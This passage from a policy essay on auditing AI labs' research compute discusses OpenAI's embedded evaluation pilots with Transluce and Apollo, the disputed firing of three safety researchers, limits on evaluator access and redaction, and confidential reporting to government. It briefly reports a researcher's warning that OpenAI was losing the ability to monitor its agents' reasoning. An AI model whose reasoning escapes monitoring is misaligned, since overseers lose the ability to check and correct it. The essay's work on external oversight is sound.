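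The pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explicitly rejects that description for its six-week project. Thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments. An audit of compute would do so. If one had existed in 2023, outsiders could have tracked whether OpenAI was meeting its 20% pledge.

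OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is fair for a first attempt. The terms also let Transluce ask for more access during the evaluation and publish which requests OpenAI declined, so readers can at least see how its access was limited.

### Whether staff can answer questions

On 8 October, safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang publicly disputed their dismissal by OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings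 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had earlier needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

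OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with outside evaluators. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeated their commitment to outside assessors. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, an employee who hears that colleagues were fired after talking to METR may well say less to the next evaluator.

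OpenAI's November terms restrict these conversations further. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

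In an audit of compute, limiting the examiner to a list of approved employees would undermine the random sample. If the 100 sampled hours came from jobs with 100 different owners and the laboratory had approved 40 of them, the examiner could question only the 40 the laboratory had chosen. The examiner also couldn't call the owners of running jobs unannounced if the laboratory had to approve each new name first.

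Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, but don't rely on the confirmation alone. The restriction would do less harm if the laboratory kept a good ledger with an edit history. If a researcher told the examiner that her manager had relabelled 40,000 hours in the last week, the edit history could prove it without her testimony. Without that history, the laboratory could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it.

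A lab could reduce employees' fear of answering auditors' questions by telling all staff in writing that they may privately answer any question about a sampled job, and that an honest answer will not count as a breach of confidentiality. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators against retaliation, but the people who lost their jobs at OpenAI were employees.

### Secret records and a public figure

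Tax examiners see a company's project files and payroll, and the law requires them to keep what they learn secret. HMRC named no claimants from its random audits, and the public knows about disputed claims by companies such as Siemer Milling only because the disputes reached court. A company can therefore show an examiner these records at little commercial risk, but the public does not learn whether its claim was sound.

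A safety share is meant for the public, so a financial audit is the better model. The auditor keeps the evidence confidential and publishes the opinion. The specimen conclusion would reveal little about any experiment, though competitors would learn how much research compute the laboratory has. If that is too sensitive, the laboratory could publish only percentages and let the examiner see the hours.

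The terms for AI evaluations let the developer withhold more than this. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same ban wouldn't work for a safety share, because much research compute goes into models that developers never release. Including those models in a total would reveal very little about any one of them.

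Amodei has also reserved Anthropic's right to redact sensitive material, but has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a developer that starts by reserving such a right has already lost the game on safety. That seems too strong for a compute certificate, which can be written with hardly any secret detail. The contract could bar the laboratory from ever redacting the share, its range, the definition or the examiner's conclusion.

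A lab could also report confidentially to government. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, generally prefer public disclosure and would reserve only particularly sensitive information for the US government. They describe a July 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A similar report on compute would let officials check a lab's stated safety share, but everyone else would have to trust the officials.

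An examiner could issue both the public certificate and the confidential report. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a compute examiner could give its own to a similar committee or to a regulator. The laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the locked ledger, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The code would reveal nothing about the jobs, but a later examiner could use it to confirm that the ledger was the same one the certificate was based on.
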